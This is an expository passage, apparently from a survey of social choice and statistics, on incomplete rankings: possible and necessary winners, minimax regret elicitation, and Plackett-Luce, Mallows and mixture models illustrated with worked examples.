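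| Rule | Possible winner, any partial order | Possible winner, ordered tiers | Possible winner, incomplete rankings | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| 2-approval | Hard | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |

The tiers are like Karl's, except that the candidates within each tier are in an unknown order instead of tied. They help with 2-approval because at most one tier contains both approved and unapproved candidates. The analyst only has to distribute one or two points among the members of that tier, much as with plurality.

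A candidate missing from an incomplete ranking could go anywhere in it, so these rankings don't help in the same way. A film a voter hasn't seen might turn out to be her favourite and push her current second choice out of the top two. In *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020) proved that finding possible winners remains hard for a broad class of scoring rules, except plurality and veto, even when no ranking is missing more than two candidates.

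Rules based on pairwise contests vary more. Possible and necessary Condorcet winners are easy to find, because moving a candidate as high as possible on every ballot improves all her contests at once, and the contests between her rivals don't matter. But Xia and Conitzer found that even checking for a necessary winner is hard under the Copeland method, which counts pairwise wins. It is also hard under STV.

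These results apply when the number of candidates can grow without limit. Xia and Conitzer note that if the number is fixed and every vote has equal weight, both problems are easy for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. Chakraborty and colleagues tested larger cases with integer programming. Their first programs were often too large to load or too slow to solve, so they added quick checks to settle as many candidates as possible beforehand. This let them find the possible winners in realistic cases.

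### Best and worst possible places

A committee that funds three proposals needs to know more than which one might come first. In the three-voter example, c comes last under every completion, although first place is undecided. In *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences*, Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) study the best and worst places a candidate can take across all completions.

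They prove that finding a candidate's best or worst possible place is NP-hard for every scoring rule, including plurality and veto. Plurality is no longer easy because of cases like the following. Suppose a candidate has no first places but wins all ties, and each voter has narrowed the choice of favourite to two other candidates. Any rival who gets a vote finishes above that candidate, whose best possible place therefore depends on the smallest group of rivals that includes at least one of each voter's two. Finding that group is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard.

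Questions about a fixed number of top places are often easier. Under the common scoring rules, an analyst can quickly check whether a candidate is certain to finish in the top three, though the time needed rises steeply as the number of places grows. But under the minimax rule, also called maximin, it is easy to check whether a candidate is certain to come first and hard to check whether she is certain to finish in the top two.

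### When almost anyone could win

The main objection to possible winners is that there are often too many of them. In the town, if Karl's tied projects share the points for their places, Ruth and Karl together give the library 5.5 Borda points, the pool 3.5, the park 2.5 and the theatre 0.5. Omar says only that the pool is better than the park, and Ines only that the park is better than the library. All four projects are possible winners. Even the theatre, which Ruth ranks last and Karl puts in his lower tier, can tie for first place with 6.5 points.

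Lang says that almost all candidates are typically possible winners when people rank only the items they know, and he considers the definitions less suitable for such data. A candidate can be a possible winner without being a likely one, as Palin was in Alaska's 2022 special election.

One reply is to count the completions in which each option wins. Omar's and Ines's records have 12 completions each, giving 144 combinations. The library wins outright in 64 of them, the pool in 51 and the park in one, and the other 28 end in ties for first place. Exact counts are hard to compute for large profiles, but Lang reports that random samples give good estimates for some rules. But counting treats every completion as equally likely, and any other weighting needs a probability model.

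### Choosing with the smallest maximum regret

Minimax regret lets a group choose without assigning probabilities to the possible completions of its rankings. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) defines the regret of a choice as the winner's score minus the chosen option's score. A choice's maximum regret is its largest regret under any completion, and the method picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

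The table shows how many Borda points each of the town's projects could fall behind each rival:

| Choice | Behind library | Behind pool | Behind park | Behind theatre | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | – | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pool | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Park | 5 | 6 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Theatre | 10 | 9 | 7 | – | 10 |

The town should choose the library, which can trail the true winner by at most four points. Each entry comes from the voter-by-voter calculation used to check for a necessary winner, so minimax regret is easy to compute for scoring rules. An option with a maximum regret of zero is a necessary winner.

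The method can choose an option that is certain to lose. Applying Lu and Boutilier's general formula to 41 voters under 2-approval gives an example. Ten voters have a and b as their top two, and another ten have b and c. The other 21 will each rank either a or c first and leave b out of their top two. Candidate b therefore has 20 points, while either a or c must get at least 11 of the 21 remaining first places, for a total of at least 21 points. The method still chooses b, because b can trail the winner by at most 11 points, whereas a and c could each trail by 21.

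Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a problem, since b is the safest compromise. That is reasonable for friends choosing a restaurant, but election officials could hardly elect a candidate who was certain to have lost. The method also relies on the score to measure how bad a mistake would be. If the score were 1 for winning and 0 for losing, every option without a guaranteed win would have a maximum regret of 1, and the method couldn't choose between them.

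### Deciding what to ask next

Minimax regret also helps choose the next question. Lu and Boutilier take the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, then find the voter whose answer could reduce that gap the most. If that voter hasn't compared the two options, they ask her to do so. If she has, they ask about a third option that might lie between the two, since each option in between changes the gap by a point.

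In the town, the library's strongest rival is the pool, and neither Omar nor Ines has compared the two. If the town asks Ines and she prefers the library, the library's maximum regret falls from 4 to 1, and the park becomes its strongest rival. If Omar then says that the library is better than the park, the library becomes a necessary winner. These two answers settle the choice, although ten pairs were missing from the two residents' records. If Ines had preferred the pool, the pool would have become the town's best choice, with a maximum regret of 3.

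Lu and Boutilier tested the method on 5,000 rankings of ten types of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from Dublin North's 2002 election, which had 12 candidates. They used the stored rankings to answer the method's questions and measured the average number of comparisons each voter had to make before the Borda winner was certain.

| Method of choosing questions | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
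| Random | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Most new comparisons, whatever their relevance | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| Sorting every voter's full ranking | 25 | 33 |

Using minimax regret took 53 percent fewer comparisons than full rankings needed in the sushi data, and 44 percent fewer in the Dublin data. A group that accepts some risk can stop much earlier. In the Dublin data, the maximum regret fell to 18 percent of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, while random questions took 24 to reach the same level. The savings were smaller when the method asked voters to name their next favourite instead of making a comparison. Dublin voters had to name 5.5 candidates on average, compared with 6.9 when everyone named candidates in turn.

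The Dublin figures probably overstate what the method would save in a real election. The simulation used only complete ballots, cast by about 8 percent of voters, so its simulated voters could answer every question. Many of the other voters may have stopped ranking because they had no further preferences. The method also questions the same people repeatedly, and each question depends on earlier answers, so voters may have to wait for one another. In simulations with completely random preferences, it needed almost full rankings.

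### Placing voters on a map

Assuming that preferences have a structure also reduces the number of completions. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) give each candidate a known position on one or more issues and assume that voters prefer candidates closer to them. For each voter, the analyst knows only a range of possible positions on each issue.

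With one issue, a voter's ranking changes only when her position crosses the midpoint between two candidates. Ten candidates have 45 such midpoints, so at most 46 of the 3,628,800 rankings can occur. Imber and colleagues show that necessary winners remain easy to find for every scoring rule if the number of issues is fixed. With one issue, possible winners also become easy to find under 2-approval and every other rule that uses only two point values.

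*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) extends the one-issue result to rules that give points to a fixed number of top places, as the Eurovision Song Contest does. The problem becomes hard again if some votes count more than others, even with one issue and four candidates under the Borda count. It is also hard with two or more issues if each voter gives a point to her top three candidates. In *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, Walsh found that possible and necessary winners can remain hard to compute under the weaker assumption that preferences are single-peaked.

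In the three-voter Borda example, a one-issue map of the candidates determines the winner. If b is between a and c, voter 3 can prefer c to b only if she is on c's side, so her ranking must be c > b > a and b is a necessary winner. If a is in the middle, voter 3 must rank b last, and a is a necessary winner. The first two voters' rankings fit either map, so an analyst who puts the wrong candidate in the middle would report the wrong winner as certain.

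## Probability models for partly observed rankings

A map of the candidates narrows down the ways a voter might complete her ranking. A probability model gives every complete ranking a probability, so an analyst can estimate how likely Ines is to prefer the pool to the theatre, although she never compared them.

The probability of a partial record is the sum of the probabilities of its completions. Ines's record has 12 completions, so its probability is a sum of 12 terms.

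Summing the probabilities of all the rankings that could complete a partial one is right only if the gaps carry no information about the person's preferences. In general, the analyst has to multiply each completion's probability by the chance that someone with that ranking would leave these gaps, and then sum. If that chance is the same for every completion, it multiplies the whole sum and doesn't affect which model fits best. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) assumes that every pair has the same chance of appearing in a person's record, whatever their ranking. The paper calls this assumption a reasonable starting point but not always realistic. It fails, for instance, if people avoid comparing items they dislike.

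### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model gives each item a positive weight w. A person picks her first item with probability proportional to its weight, picks her second from the remaining items in the same way, and continues to the end:

P(a₁ > a₂ > … > aₙ) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

Suppose a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
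|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a > c > b | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| b > a > c | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| b > c > a | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| c > a > b | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| c > b > a | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

If someone says only that a is better than c, her completions are the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 3/4. This equals 3/(3 + 1), the weight of a divided by the sum of the weights of a and c, so the weight of b has no effect. While a and c both remain, a is three times as likely as c to be picked next, and picking b first only delays the choice between them. The same holds for longer incomplete rankings, so the analyst can apply the formula to the ranked items as if no others existed. This is why, as Sibony and colleagues note, the model handles incomplete rankings easily.

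The statement "a is the best of all three" requires a to rank above b as well as c. Only the first two rows satisfy this, so its probability is 1/2. Under the model, a customer buys a with probability 3/4 when the shop stocks only a and c, and with probability 1/2 when it also stocks b. An analyst therefore needs to know what each person was choosing from.

The sum doesn't always simplify this far. "Both a and b are better than c" has probability 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12, and a long list of such statements can have a huge number of completions.

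The model's convenience relies on the strong assumption that the odds between two items never depend on what else is available. Suppose the library and the pool have equal weights, so each is the first choice of half the town. If the planners add a second, almost identical pool with the same weight, the library's share falls to a third under the model. But the two pools would probably split the original pool's supporters, and the library would keep about half the town.

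### Breaking rankings into pairs

Analysts often simplify estimation by breaking each ranking into pairwise comparisons and treating these as separate observations. Whether this distorts the weights depends on which pairs they keep. In the example, *a* should win three quarters of its comparisons with *c*.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Share of a–c pairs won by a | Implied ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
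| All pairs | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| First item against each of the others | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Neighbours only | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| Each of the others against the last item | 0.80 | 3.9 |

Keeping only pairs of adjacent items discards a's win over c in the ranking a > b > c, so a looks weaker than it is. Keeping only pairs that include the last item causes the opposite error. In the model, people repeatedly pick the best remaining item, and picking the worst remaining item doesn't follow the same rule. If a survey asks people only for their least favourite option, calculating the probability of an answer therefore requires summing over all complete rankings consistent with it.

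Even when the estimated weights are correct, breaking rankings into pairs and treating the pairs as independent overstates how much information the data contain. If the comparisons of a with c and b with c were independent, the probability that a and b both beat c would be 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 instead of 7/12. The comparisons tend to agree because both depend on where the same person ranked c.

### Connecting the comparisons

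Doubling every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only the ratios between weights. If some residents compare only the library with the park, and the rest compare only the pool with the theatre, the data can't determine all of these ratios. Doubling the weights of just the library and the park wouldn't change the probability of any record, so the data can't show whether the library is better than the pool.

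We can check for this problem by drawing a point for each item and a line between any two items that somebody compared. The resulting graph is connected if the lines link every item to every other, directly or through other items. When the comparisons are judgements of degree, such as "twice as good", two standard methods produce a unique set of weights if and only if the graph is connected (Csató and Bozóki, 2026, *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*).

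The Plackett-Luce model requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Because the data show which item won but not by how much, raising the weights of a group that always wins keeps improving the fit, so no finite weights are best.

The town's data fail this test. We leave out Karl, because the basic model doesn't allow ties, and count only the comparison Omar wrote down. The theatre has lost every comparison, so the best fit gives it a weight of zero and therefore no chance of beating any other option, based on Ruth's ranking alone. The library, the park and the pool have each won and lost, and their weights are in the proportions 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. Adding a few imaginary comparisons, as in the earlier correction for small samples, keeps the theatre's weight above zero.

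### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it:

P(r) = φᵈ / Z,

where d is the Kendall distance between r and the centre, and φ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and equals 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹). When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. When φ is close to 0, almost everyone has the central ranking.

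Colin Mallows imagined a judge who compares every pair, gets each comparison wrong with probability p, and starts again if the answers contain a cycle. This process produces the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = ½ corresponds to an error rate of one third. With complete rankings, the most likely central ranking is the Kemeny consensus, which gives Kemeny's distance-based method a statistical justification.

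Unlisted items are harder to handle under the Mallows model than under Plackett-Luce. Suppose the central ranking is a > b > c and φ = ½. The three full rankings that place a above c have probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 4/21, which add up to 16/21, or 0.76. If b didn't exist, the probability would be 1/(1 + φ), or 0.67. The probabilities differ because b lies between a and c in the central ranking, so any ranking that puts c above a must also reverse the order of b and at least one of the other two items.

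An analyst therefore can't drop the unlisted items, and summing over the completions may take too long. Lu and Boutilier prove that even calculating the probability of a set of comparisons is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. When φ is 1, the calculation amounts to counting completions, which is already hard.

Tiers like Karl's are an exception if the analyst treats the order within each tier as unknown. Every completion then reverses the same between-tier pairs relative to the centre, and the items within a tier can take any order, so the sum over completions simplifies to a short product.

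### Sampling completions by insertion

Lu and Boutilier avoid the sum by drawing completions at random. They start from a method that Doignon and co-authors published in 2004 for sampling complete rankings from the Mallows model. It inserts the items one at a time, in the order of the centre:

1. Place a.
2. Insert b below a with probability 1/(1 + φ) or above it with probability φ/(1 + φ).
3. Insert c at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, with probabilities in the proportions 1, φ and φ².
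4. Continue in the same way with any further items.

Each place that an item moves up adds one disagreement with the centre and multiplies the ranking's probability by φ, so the finished rankings follow the Mallows model exactly.

Lu and Boutilier's sampler, AMP, adapts this to a person's record. It first adds every preference that follows from her answers by transitivity. It then inserts the items as before, but only in positions that don't contradict the record. The permitted positions are always consecutive, and there is always at least one, so the sampler never has to discard a ranking and start again.

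AMP is only approximate, because it places each item without considering how the record will restrict later ones. Lu and Boutilier illustrate the procedure with the record "a over c", which agrees with the centre. *Supporting Hard Queries over Probabilistic Preferences* (2020) uses "c over a", which contradicts it. With φ = ½, the probabilities are:

| Record | Completion | Exact | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
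| a over c | a > b > c | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| | a > c > b | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | b > a > c | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| c over a | c > a > b | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| | b > c > a | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| | c > b > a | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The error is larger for the second record. AMP usually puts b below a, the more likely order under the centre, and c must then go at the top.

AMP's errors can be much worse. Suppose all rankings of ten items are equally likely, and someone ranks nine of the items in the same order as the central ranking, leaving out the item it places first. The missing item has a probability of 1/10 of being in each place, but AMP puts it at the top with probability 1/2 and at the bottom with probability 1/512.

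Lu and Boutilier prove that AMP is exact for tiers, and their simulations suggest that large errors are uncommon. With 4 to 20 items, the average gap between AMP's distribution and the true one was 1 to 5 percent of the true distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. They also give a corrected version, which accepts or rejects each sampled ranking so that the samples follow the true distribution in the long run. They used the faster, uncorrected sampler to estimate their models.

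The estimation alternates between sampling completions of everyone's records using the current centre and φ, and fitting a new centre and φ to those completions. Finding the best centre means solving the Kemeny problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so the method accepts a centre that no swap of neighbouring items can improve.

Lu and Boutilier tested this on the 5,000 sushi rankings by hiding some of the comparisons. Their models allowed for several groups of people, each with a different centre. The models fitted new rankings well when trained on 30 to 50 percent of the comparisons. With 20 percent, models with one or two groups still fitted well, but models with more groups fitted much worse.

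They also trained a model on 3,500 complete rankings and used it to predict missing comparisons for 1,000 other people. They scored it by the average probability it gave to the wrong order, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Comparisons missing, out of 45,000 | Share of these between neighbours in the person's true ranking | Average probability of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 20% | 0.43 |
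| 26,139 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 10,643 | 42% | 0.39 |
| 3,371 | 66% | 0.44 |

These predictions are only modestly better than guessing. Their accuracy seems to fall as the model gets more data about a person, but the test also gets harder, because transitivity fills in most comparisons between items far apart in the person's ranking and leaves mostly pairs that are close together to predict.

### Filling in rankings and updating the centre

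Lu and Boutilier's method returns one estimate of the centre, with no indication of how certain it is. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, use a Bayesian version that produces a probability for every possible centre. They write the model as

P(r) = exp(−αd/n) / Z,

where a larger α means closer agreement. With the Kendall distance, this is the earlier formula with φ = exp(−α/n). Their method also works with other distances, such as the footrule.

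The algorithm starts with a centre and an arbitrary completion of each person's record, then repeats two steps many thousands of times:

- **Fill in the rankings.** It proposes a new completion for each person. For a top-k list, it shuffles the unlisted items. For a set of comparisons, it picks an item and moves it within the range that the person's answers allow. It always accepts a completion that is closer to the centre, and accepts one that is farther away with probability exp(−α × increase in distance/n). With ten items and α = 5, it accepts a completion two units farther away 37 percent of the time.
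- **Update the centre.** It proposes moving one item in the centre and shifting the items in between, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new centre fits everyone's current completions. It updates α in a similar way.

Statisticians call this data augmentation. Other people's answers help to fill the gaps in Ines's ranking through their effect on the centre, and her own answer limits how the algorithm can fill them. After a settling-in period, the share of rounds in which her ranking puts the pool above the theatre estimates the probability that she prefers the pool. If someone declares a tie, the algorithm breaks it at random in each round.

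In one of Vitelli and colleagues' experiments, 60 people viewed photographs of 15 beaches, and each compared up to 25 of the 105 possible pairs. The most popular beach had an 81 percent probability of being first in the central ranking. The order was less certain lower down, where the beach in 11th place could plausibly have been anywhere from 11th to 14th. Individual preferences sometimes differed from the central ranking, and the beach in ninth place was almost certainly in the top three for four participants.

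To test the predictions, they simulated 200 people in three groups, each making about 20 comparisons among 15 items. The model predicted the right order for 79 percent of the missing pairs when it allowed for the three groups and 75 percent when it assumed a single centre. With about ten comparisons per person, the three-group figure fell only to 77 percent. The model's probabilities were also reliable, since orders given a probability between 0.70 and 0.75 were right about 74 percent of the time.

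The simulated people followed the Mallows model, which makes prediction easier, but the method also did well on real film ratings. Vitelli and colleagues converted the ratings of 6,004 users into comparisons among 200 films and held back one comparison per user. For 88 percent of users, a model with five groups gave the true order of the held-back pair a probability above one half. This result isn't directly comparable with Lu and Boutilier's, because films that a user rates differently may be easier to tell apart than neighbouring kinds of sushi.

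Vitelli and colleagues prove that, for top-k lists, leaving out the items that nobody lists doesn't change the order of the other items in the most probable centre. They used this result to combine five studies of prostate cancer, each with a list of the 25 genes whose activity differed most between patients and healthy people. The lists contained 89 different genes, although one study had measured at least 7,567. Analysing only the 89 gives the same order, but it makes the result look more certain because fewer genes could take the top places.

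### New records and contradictory answers

The algorithm has to start again whenever new people arrive. Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, avoid this by keeping many candidate settings of the centre and the other parameters, each with its own set of filled-in rankings. When new records arrive, the method multiplies each candidate's weight by the estimated probability of those records under that candidate. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them, drops most of the others and makes small random changes to restore variety. Each person can enter only once, so the method as described doesn't update someone's record when she answers further questions.

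The sequential method can also handle contradictory answers. Nine of the 60 people in the beach experiment gave answers that contained a cycle, and Vitelli and colleagues removed those patterns from the data. A record with a cycle has no completions, so summing over completions would give it a probability of zero.

Sørensen and colleagues instead assume that each person has a true ranking but reports each comparison the wrong way round with probability ε, which must be below one half. If the true ranking contradicts g of a person's p answers, the probability of those answers is εᵍ(1 − ε)ᵖ⁻ᵍ. The analyst then sums over all complete rankings, not just those that fit every answer.

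Suppose someone says that a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, and each answer independently contradicts their ranking with probability ε = 0.1. Three of the six possible rankings contradict one answer, and under each of these the three answers have probability 0.081. The other three rankings contradict two answers, which lowers the probability to 0.009. The answers therefore provide some information about the person's ranking even though they form a cycle. Fitting the model estimates ε from everyone's answers, along with the other parameters.

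Sørensen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a true ranking behind every cycle is an idealisation. Mistakes may also be more common when two items are close in a person's ranking, whereas a single ε makes every comparison equally error-prone. They mention an earlier model in which the error rate depends on the distance between the items, but don't use it.

### Estimating without a fixed formula

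The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models both fill gaps in the data by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of rankings. Sibony and colleagues assume only that a single distribution over complete rankings underlies all the data, and ask which of its features can be learned from the observed records.

Suppose half of a population ranks a > b > c and the other half ranks c > b > a. Each item then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same would be true if all six rankings were equally common. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot distinguish these populations, however many are collected, but rankings of all three items can, because b always comes second in the first population. A Plackett-Luce model fitted only to the pairwise results would have equal weights, and a Mallows model would have φ = 1. All six rankings would be equally common under either model.

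Multiresolution analysis separates the information in a ranking distribution by how many items a record must contain to reveal it. Describing any distribution over the 24 complete rankings of four items takes 23 numbers. Six of them describe the pairs. Another eight describe the four sets of three items, with two numbers for each set that its pairs don't determine. The last nine require rankings of all four items. Sibony and colleagues compare this to wavelet methods in image processing, which separate an image into coarse and fine detail.

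An analyst can then estimate the parts that the data cover and leave the rest open. If each person in the town had compared only two projects, the method would estimate the six pairwise numbers and nothing else. This avoids filling the gaps by assumption, but it predicts less. The method also needs enough data on each set of items, and ten items have 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

### When the thing to estimate is a partial order

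The Mallows model is inappropriate if some pairs have no true order, because with enough data it settles the order of every pair in the centre. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data observed*, study the order in which bishops witnessed English royal documents in the twelfth century. Higher-ranking bishops signed before lower-ranking ones, but two bishops might have had no rank relative to each other. Jiang and Nicholls therefore estimate the hierarchy as a partial order.

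In the simplest version of the model, each document independently lists the witnesses in a random order consistent with the hierarchy, with all such orders equally likely. Suppose two documents have the orders a > b > c and a > c > b. If a outranks b and c, and the hierarchy doesn't order b and c, two orders are possible, so the probability of these two lists is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With no hierarchy, the probability is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If b outranked c, the second list would be impossible.

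The best-fitting hierarchy therefore contains every relation the lists allow. When all the lists are complete and free of errors, it orders exactly the pairs on which every list agrees. The unanimity rule gives the same result, but here the result estimates a real hierarchy instead of combining opinions. b and c will stay unordered no matter how many more documents are found.

One clerk's mistake could wrongly remove a relation from such an estimate. Jiang and Nicholls allow for errors by assuming that each list is a Mallows ranking centred on a random completion of the hierarchy. They also let several bishops share a position, with identical relations to everyone else. They found that their model explained the bishops' lists better than well-known models that require a complete order.

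A document usually names only some of the bishops, and the model treats its list as a completion of the hierarchy among those present. Oddly, a third bishop's presence can change the probability that one bishop is listed before another, which cannot happen under Plackett-Luce. Suppose the only relation is that a outranks b. If only a and c sign, each comes first half the time. If b also signs, a comes before c in two of the three completions.

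### Assumptions and costs

| Approach | Main assumption | How it handles missing items | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Fixed weights determine every choice | They drop out of incomplete rankings | Needs wins in both directions between any two groups of items |
| Mallows with insertion sampling | Rankings cluster around a centre | Samples completions | Approximate, with no measure of uncertainty |
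| Bayesian Mallows | Rankings cluster around a centre | Fills in rankings repeatedly | Long computations |
| Multiresolution analysis | One distribution of any shape | Estimates only what the records determine | Many numbers to estimate |
| Latent partial order | Lists follow a shared hierarchy | Uses the hierarchy among those present | Counting completions |

Lu and Boutilier's estimation took 15 to 20 minutes for 200 films and about 4,000 users. Vitelli and colleagues' program took less than two minutes for the beaches, but one to eleven hours for the sushi rankings, depending on the number of groups. *Pseudo-Mallows for Efficient Probabilistic Preference Learning* (2022) warns that this kind of algorithm can get stuck near a centre that is only locally optimal, and proposes a faster approximation.

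A probability model may not be worth the trouble if the analyst wants only a consensus ranking. Vitelli and colleagues simulated 100 complete rankings of ten items with moderate agreement (α = 2). Their best estimate put an average of 1.7 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.3 for the Borda count. The models are more useful for predicting what a particular person would have said and estimating how likely that prediction is to be right.

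Even then, the Bayesian Mallows method gives everyone a complete ranking, including people like the councillor who can't compare some of the items.

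## Models for populations with several distinct opinions

The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models in the last section assume one set of weights or one central ranking for everybody. This works badly when people hold opposing views. Suppose 60 percent of a town ranks a > b > c and 40 percent ranks c > b > a. The best-fitting Mallows model has the central ranking a > b > c and φ = 0.72. It gives the minority's ranking a probability of 10 percent, the lowest of all six, and gives a total of 64 percent to the four rankings that nobody holds.

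*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another holds cooked meals and the third holds toys. People disagree about the best shelf, and a robot that learns one compromise from all of them may satisfy none of them. Sorting the data by person doesn't fully solve this, because one person's preferences can also vary. For example, a usually timid driver may want to drive aggressively when in a hurry.

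### Why one comparison per person isn't enough

As in the last section's example, pairwise results alone can't distinguish a town split evenly between a > b > c and c > b > a from one where each person ranks the items at random. Indifferent people who toss a coin for each choice would also split 50-50 on every pair. The three populations differ only in how one person's answers to different pairs relate to each other. The table shows how often a person gives each combination of answers when asked to compare a with b and b with c.

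| Answers | Evenly divided | Random rankings | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b, b over c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b over a, c over b | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b over both a and c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| a and c both over b | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A survey with a budget for 1,000 comparisons can therefore detect this division by asking 500 people for two comparisons each, but not by asking 1,000 people for one each.

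### Mixture models

A mixture model assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups, and that each group has its own Plackett-Luce or Mallows model. Nobody observes which group a person belongs to. If group g contains a share ω of the population, the probability of a record is

P(record) = ω₁P₁(record) + ω₂P₂(record) + … + ωₖPₖ(record),

where each P is the probability of the record under that group's model. Partial records need no new rule, since each group's model already gives them a probability.

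Suppose two groups are equally large. The first has Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, and the second has weights of 1, 2 and 4. A person's record then changes the probability that she belongs to the first group:

| Record | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | Chance of belonging to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 8/21 | 1/21 | 0.89 |
| a > c | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
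| b is the favourite | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0.50 |
| c > b > a | 1/21 | 8/21 | 0.11 |

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses these chances to estimate the groups:

1. Start with a guess for each group's share and weights.
2. Calculate each person's chance of belonging to each group, as in the table.
3. Set each group's share to the average of those chances.
4. Update each group's weights, counting a person with a 0.89 chance of belonging as 0.89 of a member.
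5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 4, the new weight of an item is the number of times the group's members picked it, divided by a sum over every choice in which it was available. Each of these choices adds the probability that the person belongs to the group, divided by the total current weight of the available items. Only items the person could have picked count as available, so "a > c" is a single choice between a and c.

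If each row of the table represents one person, the first round raises group 1's share from 50 to 57.5 percent and changes its weights from 4, 2 and 1 to about 4.3, 2.8 and 0.2. The low weight for c comes mostly from the person who put c last and the person who preferred a to c.

Each round fits the records at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so analysts usually try several starting points. Mallows groups take more work to fit because the analyst has to find a central ranking for each one.

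### A Bayesian version

In *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, Mollica and Tardella (2015) add prior distributions for the weights and group shares. With flat priors, their version of EM is the same as one Gormley and Murphy published in 2006. To measure uncertainty, they also use a Gibbs sampler, which draws many plausible values for the weights and shares by updating one set of unknowns at a time.

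The sampler relies on another way to describe the Plackett-Luce model. Imagine that the items arrive at random times, with heavier items tending to arrive sooner, and that the ranking is the order of arrival. The sampler treats the waiting times between arrivals as missing data, which makes the weights easy to draw. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a group for each person, using the current chances of membership.
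2. Draw the waiting times between the items in each person's record.
3. Draw each group's weights, given how often its members picked each item and how long they waited for it.
4. Draw the group shares, given how many people are in each group.

Mollica and Tardella ran the sampler for 22,000 rounds and discarded the first 2,000. The group numbers are arbitrary, so the sampler may swap groups 1 and 2 partway through. Averaging across rounds would then blend the two groups, so the researchers have to match up the groups between rounds before averaging.

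The model was applied to 435 customers of an online car configurator who ranked six features, about 84 percent of them completely. The best model had two groups. The larger one, with 71 percent of customers, cared most about exterior design (a weight of 0.26 out of 1) and also valued interior design (0.21). The smaller group gave price a weight of 0.44. Neither group cared much about the country where the car was made.

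Mollica and Tardella checked the model's fit by simulating new data from it and measuring how often the simulated data lay at least as far from the model's predictions as the real data did. A good model should give a proportion near 0.5, and they treated anything below 0.05 as a poor fit. The two-group model gave 0.505 for pairwise comparisons but only 0.079 for first choices. A single-group model gave less than 0.0001 for first choices.

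### When the records determine the groups

An algorithm will return groups even if the records can't determine them. For example, two equal-sized groups that give three items weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4 produce a 50-50 split in every pair. Weights of 100, 10, 1 and 1, 10, 100 produce the same splits, as does a single group with equal weights, so single comparisons can't distinguish these three cases.

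*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) defines a mixture as identifiable if different shares or weights always give different probabilities for the records, where renumbering the groups does not count as a difference. Without this property, two different sets of shares and weights may fit even unlimited data equally well.

Top-2 lists can also fail to distinguish between two different descriptions of a population. Suppose there are four items, and everyone gives equal weight to the three other than a. In the first description, half the population picks a first with probability 0.20 and half with probability 0.80. In the second, 70 percent pick it first with probability 0.293 and 30 percent with probability 0.983.

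| Place of a | 50-50 groups | 70-30 groups |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Second | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Third | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Last | 16.7% | 13.6% |

Top-2 lists show only whether a is first, second or unlisted, so they can't separate the two descriptions. Top-3 lists can.

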